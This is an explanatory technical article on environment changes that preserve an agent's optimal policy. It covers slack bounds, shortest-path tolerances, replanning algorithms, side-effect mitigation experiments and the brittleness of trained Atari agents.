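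Changes in the transition probabilities require another term. Let δ be the largest amount of probability that the change shifts from some outcomes to others, for any state and action. If a move used to succeed every time and now succeeds 99% of the time, δ is 0.01. Let H be the difference between the highest and lowest optimal values in the old room. The shift changes the expected value of the next state by at most δH, or γδH after discounting. Such an error can recur at every later step, just like a change in the reward, so the gap must exceed

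2(ε + γδH) / (1 − γ)

This limit can be much stricter than necessary. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of 15 cells with the goal just beyond one end, a reward of −1 per move, and γ = 0.9. Every move used to succeed, but on a new floor 1% of moves leave the robot where it is. The optimal values range from 0 at the goal to −7.94 at the far end, so H is 7.94 and the gap must exceed 1.43. At n cells from the goal, the gap between moving towards it and moving away is 1.9 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 1.71, 1.54 and 1.39 in the three nearest cells. Only two of the 15 cells meet the limit, although the robot should still head for the goal from all of them.

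The designer can lower the required gap by looking at where the shifted probability goes. A failed move leaves the robot only one cell away from where it would otherwise be, and the values of neighbouring cells differ by at most 1. Replacing 7.94 with 1 reduces the required gap to 0.18. All 15 cells now pass, because the smallest gap in the corridor is 0.21, at the far end, where moving away means bumping into the wall. Knowing which part of a map has changed may allow the designer to reduce the required gap further.

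An agent that only approximates its values needs a larger margin. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that even the slack is hard to verify if the actor's planning method has no guaranteed accuracy. If the method guarantees that each calculated value is within η of the true one, errors can exaggerate the gap by up to 2η before the change and reduce it by up to 2η afterwards, so the calculated gap must exceed the limit by a further 4η.

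A user who knows nothing about the robot's model can't calculate the gaps. But a manufacturer could provide them for a particular floor plan without revealing the rest of the model. The user would then only have to measure how much the mat slows the robot and how often the mat makes a move fail.

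## When is a change in one part of a map safe for an agent that travels through another?

A change in one part of a map can be safe for a robot that travels through another, either because the robot's model lacks the thing that changed or because the changed place cannot affect the best route. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest that the user move the rug off the robot's path. This leaves the policy the same because the robot's model contains no rug. The rug's new position affects only whether it gets dirty.

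A bookcase is different, because the robot has to drive around it. Moving a bookcase between two places the robot never visits may still be safe, depending on the layout of the map. To see when, suppose that the robot's map is accurate, that the robot replans after every change and, for now, that its moves never fail.

### Closing passages and opening them

We can treat the map as a set of places joined by passages. Each passage has a nonnegative weight, such as the time it takes to cross. A route's weight is the sum of the weights of its passages, and the agent takes the lowest-weight route to its goal.

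Closing or slowing passages that the robot's optimal route doesn't use leaves that route optimal. Every other route already took at least as long, and the change can only remove those routes or make them slower, while the robot's route takes the same time as before. This holds even if the user walls up every room that the robot doesn't pass through. If another route was equally fast, a robot that breaks ties by taking the first optimal action in a fixed order still follows the same route, because the change can't make any new actions optimal along it.

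The rule is one-sided. Opening or speeding up a passage elsewhere can make another route cheaper than the current one.

For passages on the route, the reverse is true, so speeding one up is safe but slowing one down can send the robot elsewhere. If the user oils a stiff door on the route and saves 2 seconds, the route gets 2 seconds faster. Any competing route gets at most 2 seconds faster, since a fastest route has no reason to go through the same door twice.

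| Change | Passage on the robot's route | Passage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Slower or closed | The best route may change | The route stays optimal |
| Faster or newly opened | The route stays optimal | The best route may change |

When the user moves a bookcase from one place off the robot's route to another, only the gap it leaves behind can make the robot change its route.

### A hallway, a storeroom and a garage

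Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 8 steps along a hallway, or in 11 steps through either a storeroom or a garage.

| Room | Steps to reach it | Steps to cross it | Steps from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| Garage | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

The user now clears some boxes out of the storeroom. If this saves 2 steps, the route through the storeroom takes 9 and the robot stays in the hallway. If it saves 3, the two routes tie and the choice depends on the robot's tie-breaking rule. If it saves 4, the storeroom route takes 7 and the robot switches to it.

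A change to the storeroom can make a different route through it the best one. For example, a second way across, past some shelves, might take 7 steps and bring the whole trip to 13. If removing the shelves cuts those 7 steps to 1, the trip falls to 7, even though the route that used to be best through the storeroom hasn't changed. The safest method is to find the best route through the storeroom after the change and compare its total with the hallway's 8. For small changes, it is enough to check that all the reductions in the room add up to less than 3 steps, because then no route can have become 3 steps shorter and the hallway is still best. This check doesn't work for a newly opened door, because there was no finite number of steps to reduce.

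The garage is safer than the storeroom even though both totals are 11. Crossing the garage takes only 2 steps, so no change inside it can save more than 2, and the robot's trip would still take at least 5 + 4 = 9 steps.

This gives a stronger rule for any region that contains all the changes and that the current route avoids. Let *a* be the lowest cost of getting from the start to the region, and *b* the lowest cost of getting from the region to the goal. Any route through the region costs at least *a* + *b*, because the part in between can't cost less than zero. If *a* + *b* is greater than the cost of the current route, no change inside the region can alter the best route. If they are equal, a route through the region can tie with the current route but not beat it.

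The region has to include everything the user alters. If the user knocks a hole in the garage's outer wall, the wall belongs to the region too, and the robot may be able to reach the region in fewer than 5 steps. The rule also fails if costs can be negative. A charging pad worth 4 steps to the robot would lower the cost of the trip through the garage to 7.

Research on the sensitivity of shortest paths contains the same rule for single passages. Ramaswamy, Orlin and Chakravarti (2001), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Shortest Path Problems and Maximum Capacity Path Problems*, define a passage's lower tolerance as the smallest length that it can have, with all other lengths fixed, while a given shortest path remains optimal. For a passage off the path, this is

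C − min(C, a + b)

where C is the length of the path and *a* and *b* are the distances to and from the passage, in whichever direction gives the smaller sum. If we treat each room as one long passage, the storeroom's lower tolerance is 8 − 6 = 2 and the garage's is 8 − 8 = 0. Two shortest-path calculations, one from the start and one from the goal, provide *a* and *b* for every passage on the map.

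The upper tolerance of a passage is the greatest length it can have while the agent's path stays optimal. By the one-sided rule, it is infinite for every passage off the path. For a passage on the path, it depends on the best route that avoids the passage. If a door in the hallway takes 1 step and the best route around it takes 11 in total, the robot should keep using the door unless it takes more than 4 steps.

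Each of these tolerances holds only if nothing else changes, so a designer can't apply several at once. Suppose 3 of the 5 steps across the storeroom are for a stiff door and 2 are for an aisle. Cutting the door's steps to zero reduces the route's total to 8, which ties with the hallway. Cutting the aisle's steps to zero reduces it to 9. Either change alone leaves the hallway optimal, but making both reduces the total to 6, which is less than the hallway's 8.

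A user who doesn't have the robot's map can still apply a rougher version of the stronger rule. Suppose the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second, its trip takes 8 seconds, and its start and goal are 6 metres apart in a straight line. A detour through any point takes at least as long as travelling in a straight line from the start to that point and then in another to the goal. The points where these two distances add up to less than 8 metres form an ellipse around the start and the goal, 8 metres long and about 5.3 metres wide. Any change more than 2.7 metres to either side of the straight line between the start and the goal is therefore irrelevant to this trip, as long as the robot only minimizes its travel time and the change doesn't let it move faster than 1 metre per second. Some safe changes will fail this test, since walls usually make the real distances longer.

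### The same route with a different policy

An obstacle that preserves the agent's route can still change the policy in other cells. Suppose the user puts a cabinet in the storeroom, 6 steps from the robot's start, and it blocks the way through. The one-sided rule guarantees that the robot will still take the hallway. But a robot already on the way to the storeroom, or inside it, may have to take a different action.

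| Steps from the start, towards the storeroom | Cost of going on (before the cabinet) | Cost of turning back and taking the hallway | Best choice before | Best choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | Turn back | Turn back |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | Go on | Turn back |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | Go on | Turn back |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | Go on | Turn back |
| 5 | 6 | 13 | Go on | Turn back |
| 7 | 4 | 15 | Go on | Go on |

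The cabinet changes the best choice in four places, and one of them is outside the storeroom.

To find which choices an obstacle changes, we can apply the one-sided rule to each cell as if the robot started there. The choice in a cell is safe if the obstacle is off the best route from that cell. If the user puts the cabinet 2 steps from the start instead, it cuts off the storeroom from that side, but the best choice stays the same in every other cell. A robot 1 step from the start would have turned back anyway, and one 3 or more steps away would have gone on.

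A slack check can't detect these differences, because Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's slack compares only trips from a fixed start. But they can matter if somebody carries the robot into the storeroom or moves its charging dock there. If the cabinet is 6 steps from the start, a trip from just in front of the cabinet that used to take 6 steps now takes 13.

Several robots may share a map but have different starts and goals, like Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's simulated cars. A closure that is off one robot's route may well be on another's, so a designer has to check every robot's route.

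Some planners never compute the choices that the cabinet alters. Schmalz and Trevizan (2026), in *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, allow partial policies, which give actions for only some states. They call the states that an agent can reach from its start by following a policy the *policy envelope*. A policy only has to give actions for the states in its envelope, apart from the goal. A robot with such a planner has no existing plan for the storeroom that the cabinet could change. If someone puts the robot there, it has to plan from that point, and it will take the cabinet into account.

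### When the robot can slip

If moves can fail, the envelope includes every cell that the robot can reach by accident. Suppose a robot crosses a wide hall 14 cells long and can dock anywhere along the far wall. As in the box-pushing experiments, each move forward succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise slides the robot one cell to the right. The robot crosses without slipping on 23% of its trips and slips at least five times on about 3%.

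Under the one-sided rule, a cabinet five columns to the right of the start is therefore on the robot's route. A robot that drifts in front of it has to go around, so its behaviour from the start has changed. But a designer who watches ten trips has a 75% chance of never seeing the robot drift that far.

Slips also create a more serious problem, because an obstacle outside the envelope can make another route *better*. Suppose the robot's current route takes 8 steps on average. A shorter route takes only 5 successful moves, but it runs along the top of a ramp. Each move has a 10% chance of sending the robot down the ramp, and it then needs 10 steps to get back to where it was. If *c* is the average number of steps for each successful move, then

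c = 1 + 0.1 × (10 + c)

which gives c = 2.22 and a total of 11.1 steps. The robot avoids the ramp.

Now the user puts up a railing along the edge. A slip then leaves the robot where it is, so each successful move takes an average of 1/0.9 = 1.11 steps and the route takes an average of 5.6 steps. The robot should switch to this route, even though the user has only blocked cells that the robot never entered. An obstacle only removes options when the robot can't slip, but when it can, the obstacle may also protect it from bad outcomes.

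The rule about reaching and leaving a region fails as well. Suppose the robot's current route to its goal takes 8 steps. It could instead use an unreliable lift, which takes it to the goal in 2 steps half the time and otherwise leaves it in a basement after 2 steps. A trip that ends up in the basement takes 20 steps in all, so the lift takes an average of 11. The basement's exit is 7 steps from the goal, so any trip through the basement takes at least 2 + 7 = 9 steps, and the rule implies that no change in the basement matters. But if clearing the basement cuts the long trip to 10 steps, the lift's average falls to 6, and the robot should take it. Each trip through the basement is still longer than the current route, but the 2-step trips bring the average below 8.

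Part of the one-sided rule still holds. If the user raises the cost of moves outside the envelope without changing where they lead, the current policy stays optimal from the start state, because its expected cost doesn't change and no other policy's expected cost falls.

In Schmalz and Trevizan's work, a planner can find an optimal policy without knowing the exact cost of reaching the goal from every state. It needs accurate values only in the envelope of its final policy, meaning the states that policy can reach. Elsewhere, the values just have to be no higher than the true costs. Slowing down a distant part of the map makes the old values there too low, so the old solution still meets these conditions. It may not meet them after a shortcut opens, because the old values may then be too high.

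In one of their examples, an agent can reach its goal by two routes, each beginning with a move that costs 2. The remaining cost on the first route is 4, for a total of 6. The remaining cost on the second is actually 2, but the planner has a stored value of 5 and calculates a total of 7. The agent therefore takes the route that costs 6 instead of the one that costs 4, even though all the values along its route are consistent with one another. A designer can make the same mistake by opening a door and then re-checking only the usual route, using old values for the rest of the map. For openings and railings, the designer has to re-check the policy in every state or rely on a margin.

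### How planners detect that they need no new plan

Robots that explore unfamiliar places constantly have to update their maps, and planning from scratch after each change can be slow. Koenig and Likhachev (2002), in *D\* Lite*, describe a robot that moves across a grid and can see only the eight cells around it. It plans a shortest path by assuming that all unknown cells are free, and plans again when it discovers an obstacle in its way. In their example, a newly discovered obstacle changes the distance to the goal for only a small number of cells, and most of these changes do not affect the robot's path.

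The algorithm, D* Lite, uses this in the following way:

1. It stores an estimate of each cell's distance from the goal. It also calculates a second estimate by looking one step ahead, at the stored distances of the neighbouring cells plus the cost of moving to them.
2. Normally the two estimates for a cell agree. When the map changes, they may disagree in cells next to the change. The algorithm puts these cells in a queue.
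3. It ranks each cell in the queue by its distance from the goal, using the smaller of the two estimates, plus a low estimate of its distance from the robot.
4. It corrects the cells with the lowest totals first, adding neighbours to the queue as needed. It stops when no cell left in the queue could lead to a shorter path for the robot.

The total in step 3 is *a* + *b*. Every cell in the garage is at least 4 steps from the goal and 5 from the robot, so its total is at least 9. If the algorithm's estimates of the distance from the robot are accurate, it will skip the garage, because the robot's path takes only 8 steps. If it uses straight-line distances and estimates that the garage is 3 steps from the robot, the total may be as low as 7. The algorithm will then spend time on the garage and find that the path stays the same.

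Koenig and Likhachev tested D* Lite on random grids of up to 40 by 40 cells, against one version that planned from scratch each time and another that did not estimate distances from the robot. D* Lite processed fewer cells than both, in some cases by more than a factor of seven. In an example from *Lazy Incremental Search for Efficient Replanning with Bounded Suboptimality Guarantees* (2022), D* Lite checked 1,255 connections between places for its first plan and 82 after a single change to the map. A variant designed to check as few connections as possible checked 154 and then 4.

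D* Lite plans from the robot's current position, so whether a change matters can vary during a trip. Halfway down the hallway, the robot is 4 steps from the goal and 7 steps from the storeroom door, so clearing the storeroom can no longer affect this trip, though it may affect the next one. A region that is too far away to matter at the start, such as the garage, stays too far away for the whole trip, because each step towards the goal reduces the remaining cost by 1 and brings the robot at most 1 step closer to that region.

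The amount of computation a change requires is a poor guide to whether the route will change. *Static and Dynamic Path Planning Using Incremental Heuristic Search* (2018) notes that repairs take more computation when the change is close to the goal, presumably because the paths of many cells pass through that area, though the robot's path may not. If a large part of the map changes, starting again can be faster than repairing the old search, and many systems that use D* Lite do so.

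Faster planners may also make repairs unnecessary. *Revisiting Replanning from Scratch* (2025) argues that some recent planners are fast enough to plan from scratch every time an obstacle appears, without information about what has changed. If they solve each problem optimally, the robot won't switch sides of an obstacle without a reason. However, these planners are guaranteed only to approach the best path as computing time grows. With limited time, a robot might choose a different path after a harmless change, or even after none.

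Changes that only add options are easier to compute with because they can't make any state worse. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (2023) uses this in an algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, where the only changes are new actions. The algorithm keeps its values accurate to within ε using an average of roughly H⁵/ε³ computation per change, regardless of the number of states. It revises a state's value only when the improvement exceeds a threshold, so an agent that plans this way may stay on its old route after someone opens a slightly shorter one.

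These methods all deal with changes to the map itself, but the test in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) also covers other kinds of changes. While planning, the agent stores formulas for the costs of its plan and of the alternatives it considered. When something changes, it recalculates only the formulas that mention the changed feature. If the plan still works and no alternative now appears to have a lower cost, the agent keeps following it.

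In one example, an agent has to buy goods at one of two markets and bring them back. A price change at a market it never considered doesn't affect the cost of either option, so the agent can ignore it. A larger order is harder to judge because it raises the cost of both options. Suppose the first market costs 10 to visit and charges 5 per item, while the second costs 16 and charges 3. The first market is cheaper for two items, at 20 compared with 22, but the second is cheaper for four, at 28 compared with 30.

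Fritz and McIlraith tried 2,574 changes to shopping problems of this kind. Each change altered one number by up to half or reversed one fact.

| Result of the change | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| The test confirmed that the plan was still optimal | 1,785 |
| The test was inconclusive, but replanning showed that the plan was still optimal | 340 |
| The plan still worked but was no longer optimal | 344 |
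| The plan no longer worked | 105 |

The old plan remained optimal after 83% of the changes. This figure depends on which changes the experimenters chose to make, and it may be quite different for furniture in a house. When the old plan still worked but the test could not confirm that it was optimal, it was optimal about half the time, which is more useful for a designer to know. The stored alternatives are mostly unfinished plans with optimistic estimates, so some look better than they turn out to be. On average, the test was about 200 times faster than planning again.

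A companion paper, *Monitoring Policy Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007), extends the method to actions with random outcomes. The agent also stores formulas for the probability of each outcome, so it can recognize that a railing has made a route safer, provided its original search included that route. The method also helps when an agent ends up in a state it hadn't planned for, either because its planner ignored an unlikely outcome or because its model was wrong. The agent takes the part of its earlier search that began from a similar expected state and recalculates whatever depends on the differences. A robot that slips into an unfamiliar column of the hall may then find that it can continue forward.

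## What happened when people changed environments in this way?

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested their scheme in simulation with a box-pushing robot and with up to 300 cars. They also asked people in a survey whether they would make such changes themselves.

### How the designer chooses a change

In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's algorithm, the actor shows the designer some sample trips. The designer picks the change with the highest utility, which is the reduction in the penalty minus the cost of the change, and the actor plans again. They test each change on a shared map before moving any furniture. If the list of possible changes is long, the designer first shortens it by finding pairs of changes that would produce nearly the same room and dropping the one with the higher cost.

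The designer tests each change separately in the original room. To test covering the rug and moving the vase together, the designer has to list the combination as a single change.

Suppose a rug covers 6 cells and the robot pushes the box across 3 of them, with a penalty of 5 for each, for a total of 15. Using the costs from the box-pushing experiment, putting a sheet over the rug has a cost of 1.2 and a utility of 15 − 1.2 = 13.8. Removing the rug has a cost of 2.4 and a utility of 12.6. A barrier around the rug has the same cost as the sheet, so the two tie if the designer expects the barrier to keep the box off the rug.

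This calculation does not favour the sheet for leaving the policy unchanged. If the designer tries the barrier first, the outcome depends on the slack. With a slack of zero, the actor will reject the barrier if the way round is longer, and the designer will then try the sheet. If the way round is the same length, the barrier can stay, and the robot will have a new route.

### Pushing boxes across a room

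Saisubramanian and Zilberstein ran the box-pushing simulation with both the slack and the tolerance set to zero. Knocking over a vase carried the same penalty as pushing the box over the rug, and moving the vase cost 1.

They ran one version in which the robot could reach its goal without causing damage and another in which it couldn't. In both, the designer needed to see at most five trips to find a policy-preserving change that prevented the side effects. Shortening the list from 24 changes to 3 gave similar results and usually halved the number of changes that the actor had to plan for. For the version with avoidable damage, Saisubramanian and colleagues report that a designer who had seen only two trips tested one change, whichever list it used. With between 5 and 20 trips, the designer tested two changes from the full list but still only one from the short list. With 50 or 100 trips,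 it tested six from the full list and all three from the short one.

A designer who has seen more trips tests more changes, plausibly because the robot has a 10% chance of sliding to the right. Over 50 trips, the robot will reach places that it never reached in five, and it may do damage in some of them. With a tolerance of zero, even a rare accident sends the designer back to the list to test another change.

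Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also tried changing the robot instead of the room. The robot followed its usual policy and received up to 500 approvals or disapprovals of its actions. It then planned again without the actions that had been disapproved. This didn't reduce the side effects, because the robot often replaced a bad action with another that was just as bad. For example, a robot barred from pushing the box onto the rug from the front might push it on from the side, because nobody has objected to that yet.

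In a second version, the robot used the feedback to train a model that predicted which other actions would cause damage. The 2021 paper reports that this helped somewhat. In the 2022 article, Saisubramanian and colleagues write that feedback failed to reduce the side effects, partly because the new policy exceeded the slack, in which case the robot ignored the feedback and returned to its original policy. With a slack of zero, feedback can't help if every clean route is even slightly longer than the route over the rug.

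The other reason they give is that the robot's state contained too little information. In a related experiment, the robot learned from feedback using only one feature, whether it was pushing the box. People approve of pushing on a bare floor and disapprove of it on a rug, so the robot got conflicting feedback for situations it couldn't tell apart.

These conditions put the feedback method at a disadvantage. In separate experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues gave robots a record of the surface type, some slack and up to 7,000 queries, and these robots learned to reduce their side effects. The box-pushing comparison shows that changing the room can work when the robot can't represent the problem and has no time to spare, the situation Saisubramanian and Zilberstein designed their method for. It doesn't show that changing the room is generally better than teaching the robot.

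### Potholes and speed limits

In the second simulation, cars drove across a 25 by 15 grid, and the designer was a road authority that divided the grid into four zones. A car received a penalty of 1 per cell for driving fast and 2 for driving slowly. Driving fast through a shallow pothole gave the passengers a bumpy ride, with a penalty of 2. Driving fast through a deep one could damage the car, with a penalty of 5.

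The authority could fill potholes, which cost 2 each and preserved the cars' policies, or lower a zone's speed limit to rule out fast driving there, which cost 0.5 per pothole in the zone.

Suppose a zone has 6 deep potholes and one car drives fast through 2 of them. Either change would remove a penalty of 10. Filling the potholes costs 12, so its utility is −2, while the speed limit costs 3 and has a utility of 7. If three cars each hit 2 potholes, the utilities rise to 18 and 27. More traffic makes it worthwhile to fill the potholes, but the speed limit always stays ahead by 9. (Saisubramanian and colleagues spread the costs over repeated trips, which narrows the lead but doesn't reverse it.)

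So the designer will choose the speed limit unless the slack rules it out. A car that crosses 20 cells at full speed has a cost of 20, and every slow cell adds 1. A slack of 25% allows up to 5 slow cells, and a slack of zero allows none. With zero slack and only one car, the designer in this example would leave the potholes as they are.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein varied the slack and the tolerance from 0 to 25%. Increasing the slack reduced side effects more than increasing the tolerance did, and a slack of 25% eliminated them at every tolerance. Filling potholes needs no slack, so any improvement from the extra slack must have come from speed limits. The cars' driving costs also depended mainly on the slack. The driving results are therefore good evidence that changing an environment can reduce damage, but much weaker evidence about changes that preserve the policy.

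Shortening the list of changes also made the designer less effective in a test with one car and a slack of 25%. A designer who considered every change prevented all the side effects after seeing ten trips. A designer who considered only four changes reduced the side effects but didn't eliminate them.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein then increased the number of cars from 10 to 300, with random starts and goals and a slack of 25%. The designer saw 100 trips by each car. Changing the roads substantially reduced the total penalty as the number of cars grew. Feedback sometimes did about as well when there were few cars, but somebody had to supervise each one, and at 500 pieces of feedback per car, 300 cars would need 150,000 pieces.

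With 300 cars, the procedure took an average of 752 seconds using the full list of changes and 491 seconds using a list of four. With 100 cars or fewer, it took about the same time using either list.

A change has to stay within every car's slack, so speed limits should be harder to use with a large fleet. If even one car's whole trip lies inside the zone, the limit doubles that trip's cost, which is enough to rule the limit out. Some of 300 random trips probably do lie entirely inside the zone, so the designer is more likely to fill potholes instead.

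### Would people do it?

To find out whether users would be willing to make such changes, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They asked them how familiar they were with AI and how well they knew English, then invited 300 participants over 30 to the main survey. After discarding incomplete answers and those that took less than a minute, they had 180 responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car.

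| Question | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% | 87.77% for a bumpy ride, 57.22% for hard braking |
| Average tolerance, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Trust unaffected by the side effect | 52.22% | 50.55% |
| Trust may suffer if nobody fixes it over time | 34.44% | 42.78% |
| Would make the change | 74.45% | 92.5% |

For the household robot, the change was to put up a protective sheet, for example where the robot sprays water on a wall while cleaning the floor. Of those willing to do this, 64.39% (about 48% of all respondents) would pay $10 for the sheet if the manufacturer didn't supply it.

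The 92.5% for the car is less relevant than it looks, because the change in that question was a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed. The sensor alters the car rather than the road, and it is meant to make the car drive differently. People may well be just as happy to have potholes filled, but the survey didn't cover that.

Also, people who say they would put up a sheet may not actually do it. Zengin (2026), in *Interventions and Expectations of Robot Vacuum Cleaner Users Towards Interior Components*, interviewed 16 people who had used a robot vacuum cleaner for at least six months, and they did rearrange their homes for it. Some put chairs on tables before every cleaning, and others raised their curtains because the robot mistook them for walls. One participant blocked the entrance to the living room with cushions. Some robots' apps let users draw virtual walls, but users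 found physical barriers more practical because the robots often lost their maps and took a long time to make new ones.

Most of these changes were meant to help the robot clean, and many deliberately changed where it went, such as putting a chair on a table to open up floor or lining up cushions to block off an area. Zengin's interviews are therefore good evidence that people will go to some trouble for a robot, even every day, but not that they will choose changes that leave its policy unchanged. The sample was small, and 7 of the 16 participants had doctorates.

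### What the evidence leaves open

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein didn't test whether a real person, after watching a real robot, would pick a suitable change. In their simulations, the designer was a program that had a model of the penalties, and the people in their survey answered questions but didn't change anything. The researchers planned to compare their algorithm's choices with human judgment in later work.

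We also can't tell from the experiments whether the change would alter a real robot's policy. The simulated robot planned exactly, using a model in which covering the rug made no difference, so its policy had to stay the same.

The designer also received a ready-made list of changes, whereas a homeowner would have to think of them first. In the box-pushing room, 23 of the 24 changes preserved the policy, so a designer choosing at random would have picked one of those 96% of the time. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that some changes require particular skills, and that their model assumes the list suits the designer's abilities. They also note that people are slow to respond and make mistakes.

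Every actor in the experiments repeated the same task. For a robot with several tasks, the designer would have to estimate the slack for all of them, and Saisubramanian and colleagues say that extending the algorithm to this case isn't straightforward.

The algorithm can also fail to account for problems that robots cause only together. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* describes warehouse robots that block a narrow corridor for human workers when several carry large shelves through it at once, though one robot alone does no harm. The designer's utility formula for groups adds up a separate penalty for each actor, so the total here would be zero, and the designer would see no reason to widen the corridor.

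That paper deals with the corridor by changing the robots' policies, and other later work from Saisubramanian's group has also returned to changing the agent. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, try to learn more from limited feedback. Their robot looks for situations where it predicted damage wrongly. It then chooses how to ask about them, such as by requesting a correction, a ranking of two actions or a demonstration, taking into account how much effort each requires and how likely the person is to answer.

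The robot adds the penalty it has learned to its task reward and computes a new policy. This approach used the feedback efficiently in four simulated settings. But it relies on damage being associated with features in the robot's state, so it can't replace a sheet if that state doesn't include rugs. It also assumes that people answer immediately and accurately.

### Designers who want behaviour to change

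Most research on designing environments for agents has the opposite aim. In goal recognition design, someone alters the environment so that an observer can tell sooner where an agent is going. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) gives the example of a robot in the middle of the bottom row of a 5 by 5 grid. Its goal is either the top left or the top right corner. The robot can move up four times without revealing which, because those moves are part of a shortest route to either corner.

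The length of this longest shared beginning is the *worst-case distinctiveness*, which is 4 here. If the designer prevents the robot from moving up from its starting cell, it has to go left or right first, and the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0. The trip still takes 6 moves, so the change passes a slack check at zero, even though its purpose was to change the robot's first move.

The designer can also protect the robot's privacy. Pozanco and colleagues remove four other moves to force the robot to go all the way up before it turns, again without making the trip longer. They also describe an airport operator who wants passengers to pass the shops on the way to their gates.

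These methods often assume that agents choose optimal plans. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) drops this assumption and trains a model to predict how hard it will be to recognize an agent's goal in a given environment. In experiments with people, the resulting environments made participants' goals easier to recognize. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) looks for ways to amplify differences in agents' behavior so that an observer can infer what kind of agent is acting.

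Some designers care about the result but not the policy. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, imagine a person who asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps. The person expects it to use a watering can, but it uses a hose, and the water shatters the lamps and starts a fire. Removing the hose would prevent this by changing the robot's plan, while covering the lamps would prevent it without changing the plan, much like the sheet over the rug.

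Sikes and colleagues look for the minimum-cost set of changes, of any kind, that brings the final state close enough to what the person expected. They object that asking people to update the environment themselves takes too much human intervention. Their own method first requires someone to build or learn a model of what the person believes about the robot.

The term "environment shaping" has another meaning in research on training robots. *Position* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024) uses it for the adjustments engineers make to a simulation's rewards, observations, actions and starting positions so that a robot can learn at all. In one test, a simulated humanoid scored 7,554 after training with all of these adjustments, but only 67 when it had to control its motors directly. Engineers make these changes before the robot has a good policy and remove them when they evaluate it, whereas the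 sheet is put down after the robot has learned its task and stays there.

In recent work, AI models automatically change environments for training. In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (2026), a model examines a robot's path through an apartment and moves one object, such as a sofa, to make the next trip harder. *EnvHarness* (2026) also uses an AI agent as the designer. The designer can block or alter another agent's actions, change how the environment responds, and edit what the agent observes, but it can't change the test for success. It is instructed to avoid making a task unsolvable, because tasks that the agent always fails or always completes are useless for training.

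## Do trained agents ignore what an optimal agent would ignore?

Trained agents often react to things that an optimal agent would ignore, such as the colour of a wall. If a neural network learns a route from camera images in which every wall is blue, it is trained to earn a high reward only among blue walls, and it may behave differently when a wall is red.

By the theorem for the rug, the set of optimal actions in a state (p, d) doesn't depend on the irrelevant part, d, so we can write it as A*(p). Suppose a network computes its action, g(p, d), from everything it observes, and d was always d₀ during training. Even if training succeeded completely, so that g(p, d₀) is in A*(p) for every p, we can't infer anything about g(p, d₁). The same actions are still optimal in front of the red wall, but the network may not choose one of them.

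For a trained network, we therefore need to know its *effective F_P*, the features that change its actions, whether or not they matter to the task. This set may include everything in view, such as the wallpaper, the time of day and the user's shadow. Repainting the wall doesn't alter the network's weights, so in one sense its policy is the same. But the robot may now act differently in the same position, which matters to a user who relies on its route.

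### Following the wrong paddle

In the Atari game Pong, an agent and a computer-controlled opponent hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is usually close to the ball's. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) tested a version in which the opponent stays still from when it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. An agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, scored 16.0 in the original game and −12.6 in the altered one, on a scale from −21 to 21. It had learned to position its paddle based on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

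A simple calculation shows why the reward didn't correct this. Suppose the agent estimates the ball's height as

w₁ × (height of ball) + w₂ × (height of opponent)

If the ball and the opponent are always at the same height in training, an agent can estimate the ball's height from a weighted sum of the two, and any weights that add up to 1 give the right answer. Weights of 1 and 0 therefore earn the same reward as 0.2 and 0.8. But if the opponent stops at height −5 while the ball flies to height 10, an agent with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 estimates 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2 and moves its paddle to the wrong half of the screen.

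Inspecting the network may not reveal the problem. Importance maps highlight the parts of an image that most influence an action. In Pong, they mark the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent relies on the ball.

Stopping the opponent isn't strictly policy-preserving, because the best shot may depend on where the opponent stands. But it doesn't make the game harder to win, since an agent that Delfosse and colleagues trained on the altered version scored 18.1.

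Recolouring is a cleaner test. In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road. When Delfosse and colleagues gave all the cars the same colour, the PPO agent's score fell from 31.4 to 24.6. An agent trained with the recoloured cars scored 32.7, so the new colour apparently did not make crossing harder.

### Old games in new colours

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. The researchers took agents trained on the original versions of 17 Atari games, most of them for 200 million frames, and tested them without further training on one to four variations of each game, which they made by overwriting values in the game's memory. Each agent played 30 episodes of each version, ten for each of three random seeds.

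The table gives typical scores for PPO and for IMPALA, another training method, which generally handled the changes best. The human scores come from a separate part of the study that covered only some of the variations.

| Game and change | PPO, before and after | IMPALA, before and after | People, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
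| Breakout: the paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Breakout: all the blocks turn red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | – |
| River Raid: new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | – |
| Freeway: all the cars turn black | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | – |
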